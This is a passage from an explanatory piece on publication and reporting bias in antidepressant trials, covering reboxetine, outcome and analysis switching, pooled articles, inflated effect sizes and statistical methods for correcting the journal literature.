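The full data also made reboxetine look worse than the SSRIs. Its odds ratio against them was 0.80 for both remission and response, while the published trials had shown no significant difference. In the combined results of the four trials that had both a placebo group and an SSRI group, the SSRIs beat placebo but reboxetine did not. Failed trials can't explain this result, because the SSRIs' advantage over placebo shows that the trials could detect an effective drug.

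The published trials had also given little sign of the side effects. In the published placebo-controlled trials, 15 of 154 patients stopped taking reboxetine because of side effects, and 16 of 156 stopped taking placebo. Across all the trials, published and unpublished, the odds of stopping because of side effects were more than twice as high with reboxetine. In Trial 049, for example, Eyding and colleagues found that 23 of 106 patients on reboxetine had stopped for this reason, compared with 3 of 104 on placebo. The company's study report, which IQWiG posted as *Studienbericht zu Studie 049*, gives June 1998 as the trial's end date and lists "None" under publication.

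They also rated the quality of the trials, which is relevant to the defence that unpublished trials are flawed. All eight unpublished trials had a low risk of bias in their overall design, though the benefit outcomes in one were inadequately analysed. The only trial with a high overall risk was 014, the published trial that the favourable figures came from. It was rated high because its randomisation and blinding were unclear and Pfizer had supplied only an addendum to the study report, so the trial itself may have been sound. Even so, poor quality can't explain why 014 was published and most of the others were not.

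Earlier assessments of reboxetine were more favorable. Two reviews, each co-written by an employee of the sponsor, found that it worked better than placebo. They included only one of the unpublished trials, although the others were complete by then. NICE, which issues treatment guidelines for England, relied on the published studies and concluded that the drug was better than placebo and as effective as other antidepressants.

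Most of Eyding's co-authors worked for IQWiG, which had been in a public dispute with Pfizer, so a reader might want a second opinion. IQWiG posted the study reports on its website, where others could check them, and European regulators did their own analysis.

### What the regulators did

In September 2010, the Federal Joint Committee (G-BA, 2010) excluded reboxetine from the drugs that doctors can prescribe under the statutory insurance system. The decision concerned what insurers pay for and did not withdraw the drug's licence.

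Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) and a European working party on drug safety disagreed with the German verdict. In *Reboxetine* (2011), the MHRA reported an analysis of response rates in 11 placebo-controlled trials, four more than Eyding's group had pooled. The odds ratio for response was 1.47 (confidence interval 1.10 to 1.97), compared with 1.24 (0.98 to 1.56) in the Eyding analysis. Only the MHRA's result was statistically significant, but the agency called the two "fairly similar", with a difference in response rates of 5 to 7 percentage points. Both odds ratios are far below the 2.47 in trial 014, so the published figures were too favourable even according to the MHRA's analysis.

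The difference between the analyses comes from the four added trials, which were mostly in hospital patients. Adding up their patients gives a response rate of 55% with reboxetine and 31% with placebo. Two of the four lasted only four weeks, short of the six-week minimum in the German protocol. The main dispute was over trial 091, a study of 52 inpatients with an odds ratio of 11.43. Eyding's group had left it out of the pooled response figure as an outlier. In a summary for doctors, also titled *Reboxetine* (2011), the MHRA said this was not an adequate reason for omitting a valid study.

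The agency's objection had some merit, since the paper was about selective reporting and left out a trial because of its result. But the German protocol ruled out pooling trials whose results varied as much as these did, and the paper reported the result of trial 091 separately. It also suggested that reboxetine might work better in hospital patients, which the MHRA thought plausible too.

The regulators who approved reboxetine in 1997 could not have seen most of the unfavourable evidence, because five of the six unpublished placebo-controlled trials ended between 1998 and 2000. Doctors already prescribing the drug by then had no journal article with those trials' main results.

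The MHRA found no evidence of benefit in mild or moderate depression. In the two trials that included such patients, 45% responded to reboxetine and 56% to placebo. The agency still concluded that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks, citing the better results in severe depression, and decided against restricting it to hospitals. emc's *Edronax 4mg Tablets*, the online product information on reboxetine for British health professionals, was updated as recently as June 2025.

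## Negative trials published as positive

In the 2008 study, 11 trials that the FDA had not judged positive were published in articles that presented the drug as better than placebo. The FDA had judged five of these trials negative (663 patients) and six questionable (1,180 patients).

Negative trials published as positive are harder to notice than unpublished ones. Turner and colleagues found that each of the 12 drugs had at least one trial that was either unpublished or published in conflict with the FDA's conclusion. Fluoxetine and controlled-release paroxetine had no unpublished trials, so each must have had at least one article that presented an unsuccessful trial as successful.

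### Changing the main outcome

A depression trial usually has several secondary outcomes, such as the score on a second scale or the clinician's overall impression of how much the patient has changed. If the primary outcome is not statistically significant but a secondary one is, the authors can report the secondary one first.

All 11 articles highlighted a positive result as if it were the primary one. Two also reported the actual primary result, which was non-significant, but gave it less prominence, and the other nine left it out. Turner's group linked this to what psychologists call HARKing, or "hypothesizing after the results are known".

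Publishing a trial as positive was easier to defend for the six questionable trials than for the five negative ones, since an investigator might honestly think that several positive secondary outcomes outweigh a miss on the primary one. An article could argue this openly and report the primary result so that readers could weigh it. The FDA had found the other five trials clearly negative, so five articles contradict its judgment even if one accepts the companies' view of every questionable trial.

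Readers could not have told from the articles alone that nine of them omitted the primary result. Few articles in the study said which outcome was primary, even when the trial had clearly succeeded, so an article that didn't say would not have stood out. Two other articles reported the non-significant primary result, but a reader could see it without knowing that the protocol had made that outcome the test of whether the trial succeeded.

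Researchers can now do some of this checking with public registries, without the FDA's files. For example, *Selective outcome reporting across psychopharmacotherapy randomized controlled trials* compared the outcomes listed on ClinicalTrials.gov with those in the matching articles for psychiatric drug trials registered between 2006 and 2015. These trials are too recent to include the ones behind the 12 older antidepressants.

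### Changing the analysis

Authors can also keep the primary outcome and change how they calculate it. Turner and colleagues described the 11 articles as departing from the prespecified methods, which covers both this and switching scales. Two analyses of the same trial can differ widely, as in the second paroxetine trial in panic disorder, where the P values were 0.38 and 0.039.

A trial's result can depend heavily on how analysts handle patients who drop out. An intention-to-treat analysis includes every randomised patient, while a per-protocol analysis includes only those who followed the trial plan, so it leaves out most dropouts. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* argues that intention-to-treat analyses are far more reliable, because patients may drop out when a drug isn't helping them or is making them ill.

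Including everyone raises a further problem, because a patient who left in week two has no score for week eight. If the outcome is the share of patients who responded, the analysts can count every dropout as a failure. If it is an average score, they need another method. The older one, last observation carried forward (LOCF), replaces the missing final score with the patient's last recorded score. A mixed model for repeated measures (MMRM) estimates each group's final average from all the scores recorded at every visit and how they are correlated between visits, without filling in individual scores. In effect, it assumes that a patient who left would have continued like others in the same group with similar scores up to then.

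In an invented trial, the drug and placebo groups each have 100 patients. After two weeks, 30 patients leave the drug group and 20 leave the placebo group. Those who leave and those who stay both have an average Hamilton score of 20 at that point. By the end, 42 of the 70 patients still on the drug and 36 of the 80 still on placebo have responded. The final scores of all the patients who stayed average 12 on the drug and 14 on placebo.

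| Analysis | Drug | Placebo | Drug's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response, only patients who finished | 60% | 45% | 15 percentage points |
| Response, all patients, dropouts counted as failures | 42% | 36% | 6 percentage points |
| Average score, mixed model | 12 | 14 | 2 points |
| Average score, last observation carried forward | 14.4 | 15.2 | 0.8 points |

The patients and their scores are the same in every row. With a standard deviation of 8 points, the effect size is 0.25 by the mixed model and 0.10 by LOCF. The LOCF estimate is smaller because more patients left the drug group, and they left before they had time to improve. If more had left the placebo group, LOCF could have favored the drug instead.

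Both methods have weaknesses. LOCF assumes that patients stay as ill as they were when they left, which is doubtful in an illness from which people often recover without treatment. The mixed model counts improvement as a drug effect even in people who had stopped taking the drug, perhaps because they couldn't tolerate it. Many statisticians prefer the mixed model. A company that names it in the protocol is doing nothing wrong, but choosing between the two methods after seeing both results is a problem.

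The best evidence on how companies made such choices comes from Sweden. In *Evidence b(i)ased medicine*, Melander, Ahlqvist-Rastad and colleagues (2003) used the full study reports that companies had submitted to the Swedish regulator, where Melander was a statistician. The reports covered 42 short-term, placebo-controlled trials of five selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors that Sweden approved between 1989 and 1994. All but one report gave both an intention-to-treat and a per-protocol analysis.

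Only two of the 25 stand-alone articles on these trials gave both analyses, and only 24% gave the intention-to-treat result, which was usually less favourable. When Melander and colleagues compared response rates, they counted dropouts as failures, while the articles usually left them out. In the most extreme case, the article reported an advantage over placebo of 51 percentage points, but the intention-to-treat analysis showed no difference. Five other articles overstated the advantage by 10 to 25 points. The overstatement tended to be larger in smaller trials.

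Selective reporting of analyses changed how the drugs compared. Melander's group identified the five drugs only by number. Drug 2 had a marginal effect across all the submitted trials but looked about as good as most of the others in the published data. Drug 4 looked substantially better than its competitors in the published data, but not in the submitted trials. For both drugs, the published data included patients from every submitted trial, so missing trials can't explain the difference. Melander's group concluded that selective reporting of analyses had distorted the published estimates more than anything else they examined.

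Counting every dropout as a failure is a strict standard, since someone who leaves a trial because they moved house may still have benefited. But the files show that the companies had both results when the articles appeared, and the articles usually reported the better one.

An informed reader can detect part of this. If an article gives the number of patients randomised and the number who responded, the reader can recalculate the response rate, counting dropouts as failures. Average scores can't be recalculated this way without the dropouts' individual scores. Even if the article reports a per-protocol analysis or a mixed model, the reader can't tell whether the company had planned to use it.

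### Two desvenlafaxine trials in one article

The published result for desvenlafaxine, which the FDA approved in 2008, probably depended on the method of handling dropouts. Trial 309, in Europe, had 364 patients and trial 317, in the United States, had 350. Each compared desvenlafaxine at 200 or 400 mg a day with placebo and included a third group on venlafaxine, an older antidepressant. The FDA judged both trials negative. Neither was published separately, but a 2008 article pooled their results and reported that desvenlafaxine had beaten placebo.

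Pooling trials makes it easier to reach significance. By the formula Turner's group used to convert P values, each desvenlafaxine trial alone needed an effect size of about 0.26 to be significant. The pooled trials had about 470 patients on desvenlafaxine or placebo, which lowers the threshold to about 0.18.

For the 2022 update, Turner and colleagues checked whether pooling the two trials could explain the article's positive result. They pooled the primary results that the FDA had reported and got an effect size of 0.10 (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.28, P = 0.27), so pooling alone would not have made the result significant. The article had also replaced LOCF, the primary method in both trials, with a mixed model. To be significant, the pooled result needed an effect size of at least about 0.18 by the same formula, nearly twice what the primary method gave.

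The article did contain the non-significant results of the individual trials, starting on the fifth page of the results section, while the pooled result was in the abstract and at the start of the results. A patient reader could therefore have learned that neither trial had succeeded by itself, but would have needed the FDA review to check which analysis the company had promised to use. Turner and colleagues did not object to combining trials as such. They would have counted the two as transparently published if a joint article had highlighted both non-significant results.

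The article may well be right that desvenlafaxine works better than placebo. Four of the drug's nine trials were positive, and the pooled interval for trials 309 and 317 includes 0.24, the drug's average effect in the FDA data. But trials 309 and 317 both failed, so a doctor who counted the article as further support for the drug would have been mistaken.

Unsuccessful trials of drugs other than desvenlafaxine also appeared in pooled articles. Among 105 trials, de Vries and colleagues found that 21 of the 51 without a positive verdict had appeared only in pooled articles, compared with two of the 54 positive ones. They found 107 pooled articles on trials that had no article of their own. Of these, 88 had a positive conclusion and 14 a neutral one. The other five had negative conclusions, all about harms rather than a drug's failure to beat placebo.

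Suicidal behaviour is too rare for one trial to measure, so researchers could establish its link with antidepressants convincingly only by pooling many trials. But the choice of what to pool can also hide a problem. One article on the safety of sustained-release bupropion pooled patients taking anything from 50 to 400 mg a day, although the FDA had approved only 300 to 400 mg. De Vries and colleagues point out that low doses tend to cause fewer side effects, so including them probably made the drug look safer than it is at the doses doctors prescribe.

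### One trial in several articles

Pooled articles also allowed data from the same patients to be published repeatedly. In the Swedish files, 21 of the 42 trials contributed to at least two publications, and three contributed to five. Drug 3 had no duplicate publication, while three trials of drug 1 each had two stand-alone articles, and two sets of its trials each appeared in three pooled articles.

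A reader would have struggled to spot the repetition. None of the pooled articles on drug 1 referred to the others on the same set of trials. For each set, two of them had different first authors and the third had a single author. The pooled results also differed slightly between articles. For drug 4, the pooled article was presented as a review of multicentre controlled studies but didn't identify them. Two of the trials were later published separately, with no author in common and no mention that their results had already been published.

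Three articles on drug 2 pooled results from the same eight trials. The first covered two of them, the second all eight and the third five. The first two appeared at the same time, one as "a double blind comparison" and the other as "a large multicentre study". They shared an author but didn't cite each other. The third was supposed to be an intention-to-treat reanalysis of the eight-trial article, but it covered only five of the trials and didn't tell readers that three were missing.

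Melander and colleagues found no sign that duplicate publication had caused major bias in estimates of how well the drugs work, although anyone combining the published results would have counted some patients twice. They pooled the published results in two ways, first removing every duplicate, then removing only those that a reader without the files could probably have recognised. The response rates hardly differed.

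Repetition could still affect a doctor who reads articles without calculating an average, because five articles look like more support than one. The practice also seems to have become more common. De Vries and colleagues note that the Swedish study found at most six pooled articles for any one drug, far fewer than they later found for duloxetine. Some of the later articles seemed redundant to them, such as the eight that compared venlafaxine with selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors and the three that compared escitalopram with citalopram.

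### Wording and citations

An article can report the right primary outcome, analysed as planned, and still leave the wrong impression. Researchers use "spin" to mean reporting that could mislead readers about a result. When a trial's primary outcome is non-significant, authors might still conclude that the drug works, or write about how well patients tolerated it instead.

*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* followed the 105 trials from the FDA's assessment to the published abstract. All but one of the 53 positive trials were published. The table shows how many of the other 52 remained at each step.

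| Trials without a positive FDA verdict | Number |
|---|---|
| In the FDA's files | 52 |
| Published | 25 |
| Main outcome still reported as negative | 15 |
| Abstract does not conclude that the drug works | 10 |
| Article plainly reports no advantage over placebo | 4 |

Half of the trials in the FDA files were unsuccessful, but only four of the 77 published trials (5%) plainly reported an unsuccessful result. Ten unsuccessful trials were published as positive after changes to their outcomes like those in the 2008 study. Turner's two comparisons list 13 such trials in nearly the same set, because researchers classified some trials differently.

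One of the five misleading abstracts came from a 1986 article on fluoxetine by Rickels and colleagues. The article reported a nonsignificant P value of 0.10 for the primary outcome but concluded that fluoxetine's effect was "significantly more marked than the effect produced by placebo". A doctor would have had to read beyond the abstract to see that the results did not support this conclusion.

The last step in the table, from ten trials to four, is more debatable. Five of the six articles excluded at that step had what the researchers called mild spin, such as a remark that patients on the drug did at least numerically better. The sixth had no abstract, and its discussion section mentioned a "trend for efficacy". An author who mentions a small numerical advantage may be describing the data fairly. If all six count as honest reports, ten of the 77 published trials (13%) were reported as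 unsuccessful, which is still far below the half in the FDA's files.

Wording seems to influence readers. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* cites a randomised trial of cancer abstracts as evidence that spin makes people think a treatment is more beneficial.

A doctor also has to find the negative articles, and many people find articles through the reference lists of other articles. By January 2016, positive antidepressant trials had been cited an average of 92 times and negative ones 32 times. Part of the reason may be that the positive trials appeared in journals whose articles are cited more often (median impact factor 3.5 against 2.4). Among the negative trials, those with spin in the abstract averaged 36 citations, against 25 for those with a clearly negative abstract, but with so few trials that difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.50).

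Researchers can detect citation bias only by comparing articles. Once they know which published trials succeeded, they can count each trial's citations in public databases. If they classified the trials by what the articles reported, they would underestimate the bias, because the ten switched trials would count as positive.

### Intent and the direction of the changes

An article can differ from its protocol for innocent reasons. Statistical methods improve during the years a trial takes, and a secondary outcome may matter more to patients than the primary one. Turner and colleagues wrote that the 11 articles conveyed a positive result "in our opinion", and did not accuse any author of deceit. De Vries and colleagues found that 97 of the 107 pooled articles had at least one author employed by industry. They thought this raised the question of commercial motives, but said they couldn't be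 certain of the intent.

Direct evidence of intent has to come from other documents. The critical essay *Our Censored Journals* cites internal papers as showing that the company planned to publish the positive parts of Study 329, a trial of paroxetine in children that it privately regarded as a failure.

Without such papers, the best clue to why authors changed outcomes and analyses is the direction of the changes. If the reasons were purely scientific, some of the changes should have made a drug look worse. In the 2008 study, 11 of the 14 unsuccessful trials with their own article appeared as successes, and none of the 37 published positive trials appeared as a failure.

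The contrast is a little less damning than it looks, because the study recorded whether the verdict changed, not every change of method. A trial with a strong result could switch to another outcome and still come out positive, so an innocent change would often have gone undetected among the 37. But some innocent changes should have been detected, because a trial that only just reaches significance on one outcome will often miss it on another, and an author who didn't care about the result would sometimes have reported the miss.

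The same pattern appears outside psychiatry. *Bias, Spin, and Misreporting*, a commentary on Rising and colleagues' comparison of FDA reviews with published articles, reports that the articles on trials from 33 drug applications left out about a quarter of the primary outcomes. Where the articles differed from the reviews in outcomes, analyses or conclusions, the vast majority of the differences favoured the sponsor's new drug.

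## How much the published effect sizes were inflated

Turner and colleagues calculated the average effect size twice to measure how much missing and altered trials had raised the drugs' apparent benefit. The FDA's data for all 74 trials gave 0.31 (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.35). The 51 published trials, as reported in the journals, gave 0.41 (0.36 to 0.45), which is 32% higher. On a scale with a standard deviation of 8 points, the drugs would beat placebo by about 2.5 points according to the FDA data and 3.3 according to the journals.

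The published effect size was higher than the FDA figure for all 12 drugs. If each drug had been equally likely to come out higher or lower, this would happen only about once in 4,000 tries. The increase ranged from 11% for controlled-release paroxetine to 69% for nefazodone, with a median of 32%. The percentages depend partly on the starting FDA figure. Bupropion rose from 0.17 to 0.27, an increase of 55%, while venlafaxine rose by nearly the same amount, from 0.40 to 0.51, an increase of only 28%.

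### Missing trials and altered results

Turner's group also calculated the average effect size for the 51 published trials from the FDA's figures instead of the journals'. It was 0.37 (0.33 to 0.41), compared with 0.15 (0.08 to 0.22) for the 23 unpublished trials. Leaving out the unpublished trials therefore raised the average from 0.31 to 0.37, and the journals' versions of the remaining results raised it to 0.41. By subtraction, about 0.06 of the inflation came from missing trials and 0.04 from altered reporting, though the study did not report this split itself.

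The split of the inflation between altered reporting and missing trials depends slightly on the order of the steps. Replacing the FDA's figures with the journals' for the published trials first, while keeping the unpublished trials, gives an average effect size of about 0.34 when the two groups are weighted by number of patients. Altered reporting then accounts for 0.03 of the inflation and missing trials for 0.07. Missing trials contributed more in either order, though neither part looks like chance. The P value was below 0.001 for the difference between published and unpublished trials, and 0.003 for the difference between the journals' and the FDA's figures for the same trials.

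Altered reporting had this effect even though only 11 articles contradicted the FDA's verdict. Those articles covered about a fifth of the patients in published trials, so if they accounted for the whole 0.04, their effect sizes must have been about 0.2 too high on average. Other articles probably contributed too. An article on a successful trial can exaggerate the benefit without changing the verdict, for example by leaving out dropouts. Moreno and colleagues thought that switches from intention-to-treat to per-protocol analysis explained part of the gap between the published and FDA figures.

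The split also varies a good deal between drugs. In the table, the last two columns come from subtracting the others.

| Drug | All trials, FDA data | Published trials, FDA data | Published trials, journal data | Added by missing trials | Added by altered reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nefazodone | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Sertraline | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Bupropion (sustained release) | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
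| Paroxetine (controlled release) | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| All 12 drugs | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Journals had published only two of sertraline's five trials, yet most of the inflation in its effect size came from altered reporting of those two. In the FDA data, the unpublished trials averaged 0.18 and the published ones 0.30, so leaving out the unpublished trials made a modest difference. For bupropion, all the inflation came from leaving out two unpublished trials, since the journal figure for its one published trial matched the FDA's. Figures for single drugs are uncertain because they come from so few trials. The confidence interval for the published bupropion trial, for example, runs from 0.01 to 0.53.

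Even in the unpublished trials, the drugs did better than placebo on average. The average effect size was 0.15, less than half that of the published trials, but its confidence interval lies entirely above zero. Turner and colleagues also found that each of the 12 drugs beat placebo when they combined all the trials of that drug.

### Changes in the ranking of the drugs

In *Impact of Reporting Bias in Network Meta-Analysis of Antidepressant Placebo-Controlled Trials*, Trinquart, Abbé and Ravaud (2012) used Turner's data to find out how much the exaggeration in journals had changed the comparisons between drugs. If journals had exaggerated every antidepressant's effect by the same amount, a doctor choosing between two of them would not have been misled.

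The data compare each drug only with placebo, so any comparison between two drugs must be indirect. If one drug beats placebo by 0.40 and another by 0.30, the first seems better by 0.10. A network meta-analysis makes all such comparisons at once and estimates how uncertain each one is. Twelve drugs form 66 pairs, and Trinquart's group estimated the difference for each pair twice, once from the journal data and once from the FDA data.

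For 30 of the 66 pairs, the two estimates differed by at least 100%, so the journal data either more than doubled the difference or reversed it. In 13 pairs, including mirtazapine and venlafaxine, the journal data favored a different drug than the FDA data did. Venlafaxine was slightly ahead in the FDA data, at 0.40 against 0.35, but mirtazapine was ahead in the journals, at 0.57 against 0.51. The percentages are large because the true differences between these drugs are small, and even modestly inflating one drug's effect size can exceed them.

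The journal data also exaggerated the differences between the drugs. Nine pairs differed significantly in the journal data, compared with two in the FDA data. Mirtazapine gained the most, with its estimated probability of being the best of the 12 drugs rising from 7.3% in the FDA data to 30.2% in the journal data. The probability for extended-release venlafaxine fell from 25.7% to 14.9%, although its published effect was inflated too. Paroxetine ranked first in both datasets, tied with mirtazapine in the journal data, but its probability of being the best was only 34% in the FDA data, so the corrected ranking is also uncertain. Trinquart and colleagues wrote that they aimed to study the bias, not to rank the drugs.

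They used the same subtraction to measure how each source of bias affected the 66 comparisons between drugs. Missing trials alone changed the typical comparison by 60.6%, and altered reporting alone changed it by 56.2%. The two effects were almost equal here, although missing trials had the larger effect on the overall average. Both results can hold because bias distorts a comparison between two drugs only when it affects them unequally. Altered reporting added 0.11 or 0.12 to the effect sizes of nefazodone, sertraline and mirtazapine, but almost nothing to those of bupropion and citalopram.

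Trinquart's group also tested a hypothetical case in which journals misreported only one drug. They used the journal data for that drug and the FDA data for the other 11, and repeated this for each drug in turn. The misreported drug ranked first in five of the 12 analyses. Mirtazapine's probability of being the best drug rose from 7.3% to 80.6%. A company that hid its failed trials would therefore gain most if its competitors published theirs.

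### How many trials should have succeeded

An average effect size implies how often trials should produce significant results, so a reader can check whether the two are consistent. A trial's power is the probability that it will produce a significant result, given some true effect. With 75 patients in each group, the observed effect has to exceed the threshold of about 0.32 calculated earlier to be significant.

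If the true effect is 0.31, the threshold for statistical significance lies just above the middle of the expected results, and about 47% of trials will pass it. If the true effect is 0.41, the threshold lies about half a standard error below the middle, and about 70% will pass. The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive, which fits a true effect of 0.31, for which one would expect about 35.

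The 94% success rate in the journals fits neither figure. If each of the 51 published trials had a 70% chance of success, the probability of 48 or more successes would be about 3 in 100,000. A 94% success rate would be expected only if the true effect were about 0.58 or the trials had been about twice as large.

This calculation wrongly assumes that every trial had two equal groups, all the trials were the same size and all the drugs were equally effective. With 75 patients per group, a trial of a drug with bupropion's FDA average of 0.17 would succeed less than a fifth of the time, and one with paroxetine's 0.42 nearly three-quarters of the time. The FDA's 0.31 and 51% also come from the same trials, so the good fit between them is not independent proof that 0.31 is correct. It shows only that the FDA's two figures are compatible, unlike the journals' two figures.

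Inflated effect sizes can lead investigators to enrol too few patients in new trials. Investigators often choose a trial's size to give it an 80% chance of success. If they expected an effect of 0.41, they would enrol about 95 patients per group. If the true effect were 0.31, they would need about 165 per group, and little more than half of the smaller trials would succeed. Turner and colleagues made the general point that trials planned this way waste money and their patients' contributions.

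In 2007, Ioannidis and Trikalinos proposed a general version of the plausibility check, known as a test for excess significance. In *A test for reporting bias in trial networks* (2014), Trinquart, Ioannidis and colleagues extended it to sets of trials on several treatments and tried it on Turner's data. The test avoids most of the simplifications above. For each drug, the analyst assumes a plausible true effect and uses each trial's actual size to calculate its power, the chance that it would produce a significant result. The sum of these chances is the expected number of significant trials, and a binomial test shows whether the observed number is too high. The researchers treated P values below 0.10 as a warning.

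They took the plausible effect for each drug either from the average of its trials or from its largest trial alone.

| Data | Source of the plausible effect | Significant trials observed | Expected | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journals | Average of the drug's trials | 41 | 35.3 | 0.05 |
| FDA | Average of the drug's trials | 38 | 34.5 | 0.24 |
| Journals | Largest trial | 41 | 31.3 | 0.002 |
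| FDA | Largest trial | 38 | 29.0 | 0.02 |

The expected 35.3 positive trials are 69% of those published, which is close to the result of the simple calculation above. The observed number is 41, rather than the 48 that the articles presented as positive, because the test uses P values recalculated from each trial's overall effect size. A trial with several doses may have looked positive in its article without being significant on average. The excess of positive results in the journals is therefore smaller than a comparison of 94% with 70% suggests.

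When the test used average effects, it indicated possible bias in the journal data but not in the FDA data, as it should if the FDA data are unbiased. When it used the effect from each drug's largest trial, it indicated possible bias in both. Trinquart's group thought the result for the FDA data might be correct, because even those data may contain some bias. The version based on the largest trial was also more reliable in their simulations. But with about six trials per drug, the largest could easily have understated the effect by chance.

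In the simulations, a negative result did little to rule out bias, and the test gave too many false alarms when the true effect varied widely between trials. The researchers also applied the test to schizophrenia drugs, for which journals had published 20 of the 24 trials in the FDA files. Of the published trials, 19 were significant, against an expected 18.1 when they used the average effects (P = 0.43). When a drug works well enough for nearly every trial to succeed, there is little room for an excess of significant results. Even when the test finds a clear excess, readers can't tell from it whether trials are missing or altered, or what the true effect is.

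### Correcting the journal average without the FDA files

Other statistical methods try to estimate the true effect from the published trials alone. Turner's data are useful for testing them because their estimates can be checked against the FDA figure. In *Exploring and accounting for publication bias in mental health*, Mavridis and Salanti applied three corrections to both the journal and FDA data. A good method would reduce the journals' 0.41 to about 0.31 and leave the FDA's 0.31 roughly unchanged.

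| Method | Journal data | FDA data |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Trim and fill | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Selection model | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Regression on the standard error | 0.13 | 0.20 |

Trim and fill removes small trials with unusually large effects from the funnel plot until the plot is symmetrical, then averages the rest. It then puts the removed trials back, along with an invented mirror image of each. Mavridis and Salanti's analysis added 18 invented trials to the journal data, close to the 23 that were missing, but it closed only half the gap between the journal and FDA averages.

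A selection model estimates how likely each trial was to be published and adjusts the average effect size accordingly. Published trials alone don't provide enough information to do this, so Mavridis and Salanti asked nine psychiatrists to estimate the chances of publication. On average, the psychiatrists gave an antidepressant trial with 40 patients per group a 35% to 45% chance, and one with 400 per group a 75% to 85% chance. Mavridis and Salanti then fitted the model to the journal data and estimated a strong correlation (0.81) between a trial's effect size and its propensity to be published.

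The inference was right, but the corrected average was still 0.04 too high. Altered reporting is a likely reason. Adding the unpublished trials to the journal data without correcting the published results gives about 0.34, as calculated earlier. The model's 0.35 is close to that, so its correction may have accounted fairly well for the missing trials and left out only the changes within the published articles.

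The regression method fits a line to the trials' effect sizes and standard errors, then estimates the effect in a perfectly precise trial, where the standard error is zero. For the journal data, this gave 0.13, less than half the unadjusted FDA figure. It also lowered the FDA figure by a third, to 0.20, although no trials were missing from the FDA data, so relying on this method would be misleading.

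In 2009, Moreno and colleagues had more success with a different regression, which related each trial's effect size to its variance (the square of the standard error). Their corrected average was similar to the FDA's and closer to it than the trim-and-fill average was.

The choice between standard error and variance can change the estimate a great deal. Suppose that published trials with 75 patients per group have an average effect of 0.45, and those with 200 per group an average of 0.35. Their standard errors are about 0.163 and 0.100, and a straight line through the two points reaches 0.19 when the standard error is zero. Their variances are about 0.027 and 0.010, and a straight line through those points reaches 0.29 when the variance is zero.

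When a drug works, a large enough trial will almost always succeed, so selective publication hardly affects the largest trials. The inflation should therefore level off as the standard error approaches zero, whereas a straight line fitted on the standard error keeps falling. This is a good reason to use the variance instead. Stanley (2013) reports simulations in which a correction based on the squared standard error greatly reduced the bias, and counts the antidepressant analysis among the correction's successful applications. Still, a researcher with only the journal articles would have had two respectable methods, one of which gave an effect size more than twice the other's 0.13.

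Moreno's group also used funnel plots with shading to mark which results are statistically significant. *Contour enhanced funnel plots for meta-analysis* (Palmer, Peters and colleagues, 2009) presents software for drawing them. If the gaps in a plot fall mainly where results would be non-significant, selective publication is a more likely explanation than some other difference between small and large trials. The journal data showed this pattern. But the shading cannot prove that the seemingly missing trials exist, and Sterne (2011) lists chance and real differences between trials as other possible causes of a lopsided plot.

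### Where the corrections fail

These averages combine all 12 drugs, which gives the correction methods about 50 published trials to work with. Doctors prescribe one drug at a time, however, and correction is harder for a single drug, which had only about four. The earlier paper by Trinquart and colleagues on correction methods estimated each drug's effect separately. Its uncorrected journal figures differ from the FDA's by an average of 0.11 per drug. The selection model reduces this average error to 0.04, but the regression, which used the standard error, raises it to 0.15.

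The selection model's three largest errors were for sertraline (0.36, against the FDA's 0.25), nefazodone (0.35 against 0.26) and mirtazapine. Altered reporting had also raised the figures for these three drugs the most. The model gives extra weight to the kinds of trial that tend to go unpublished, which cannot correct a result that an article has changed. The model overcorrected for fluoxetine, which had no unpublished trials. It reduced the drug's effect from 0.27 to 0.22, below the FDA's 0.26, because it assumed that bias worked similarly for all the drugs.

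That assumption is the usual remedy for having few trials. Moreno, Sutton and colleagues (2011) made a similar one when they extended their regression to single drugs, using the trials of all 12 to help estimate the bias in each. They reported that the method performed well against the FDA data. The assumption is reasonable for Turner's trials, which were all company-funded, placebo-controlled and registered with the FDA. It would be harder to defend for a mixture of old and new trials, or for trials of a company's drug against a competitor's, where the direction of the bias may depend on who funded the trial.

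Researchers have tested most of these methods on the same 74 trials, so a method that works on them may not work on trials of other treatments. Turner and colleagues used the same trials as the baseline for the 2022 update.

Moreno's group also warned, in a passage Palmer and colleagues reprinted in their slides, that the correction methods are mainly for measures of benefit, where non-significant results are the most likely to be missing. With side effects, a company may have a reason to leave out significant results instead, so a correction that assumes the non-significant ones are missing could make a drug look safer or more dangerous than it is.

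## Harms and trials in children

Turner's group could check articles on a drug's benefit against the FDA's verdicts, but there are no such verdicts for side effects. Trial protocols seldom specify which side effects to test or how. For Study 329, a trial of paroxetine in adolescents, the company planned to compare side effects mainly with descriptive statistics. According to *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015), the company didn't specify in advance which medical dictionary it would use to classify them.

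Clinicians describe side effects in their own words, and someone then assigns each description to a standard term. A suicidal act could be recorded as "suicide attempt", "self-injury" or "emotional lability" (unstable moods). If similar events are recorded under different terms, each term may have too few cases to stand out.

Serious events are also rare. In 2006, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), the maker of paroxetine, reviewed five of its trials in children and adolescents. Suicidal thoughts or behaviour had occurred in 22 of 642 patients on paroxetine (3.4%) and 5 of 549 on placebo (0.9%). At these rates, a trial with 90 patients per group would be expected to have about three cases on the drug and one on placebo, and would have only about a 5% chance of finding a significant difference. It would need more than 500 patients per group for an 80% chance. A paper may therefore be accurate in reporting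 that side effects did not differ significantly from placebo, even if the trial was too small to have much chance of detecting a difference.

Articles often leave out the details readers need to add up cases of harm from several trials. McGauran and colleagues cite an analysis of 192 randomised drug trials in which only 46% of the publications reported how often patients stopped treatment because of specific toxic effects.

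### The paediatric trials

The FDA never approved paroxetine for children or adolescents, but American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other uses. In 2002, they wrote 2.1 million paroxetine prescriptions for patients under 18. GSK had run at least five trials of the drug in children and adolescents but published only one, Study 329, so nearly all the evidence on whether these prescriptions were justified was in the company's files.

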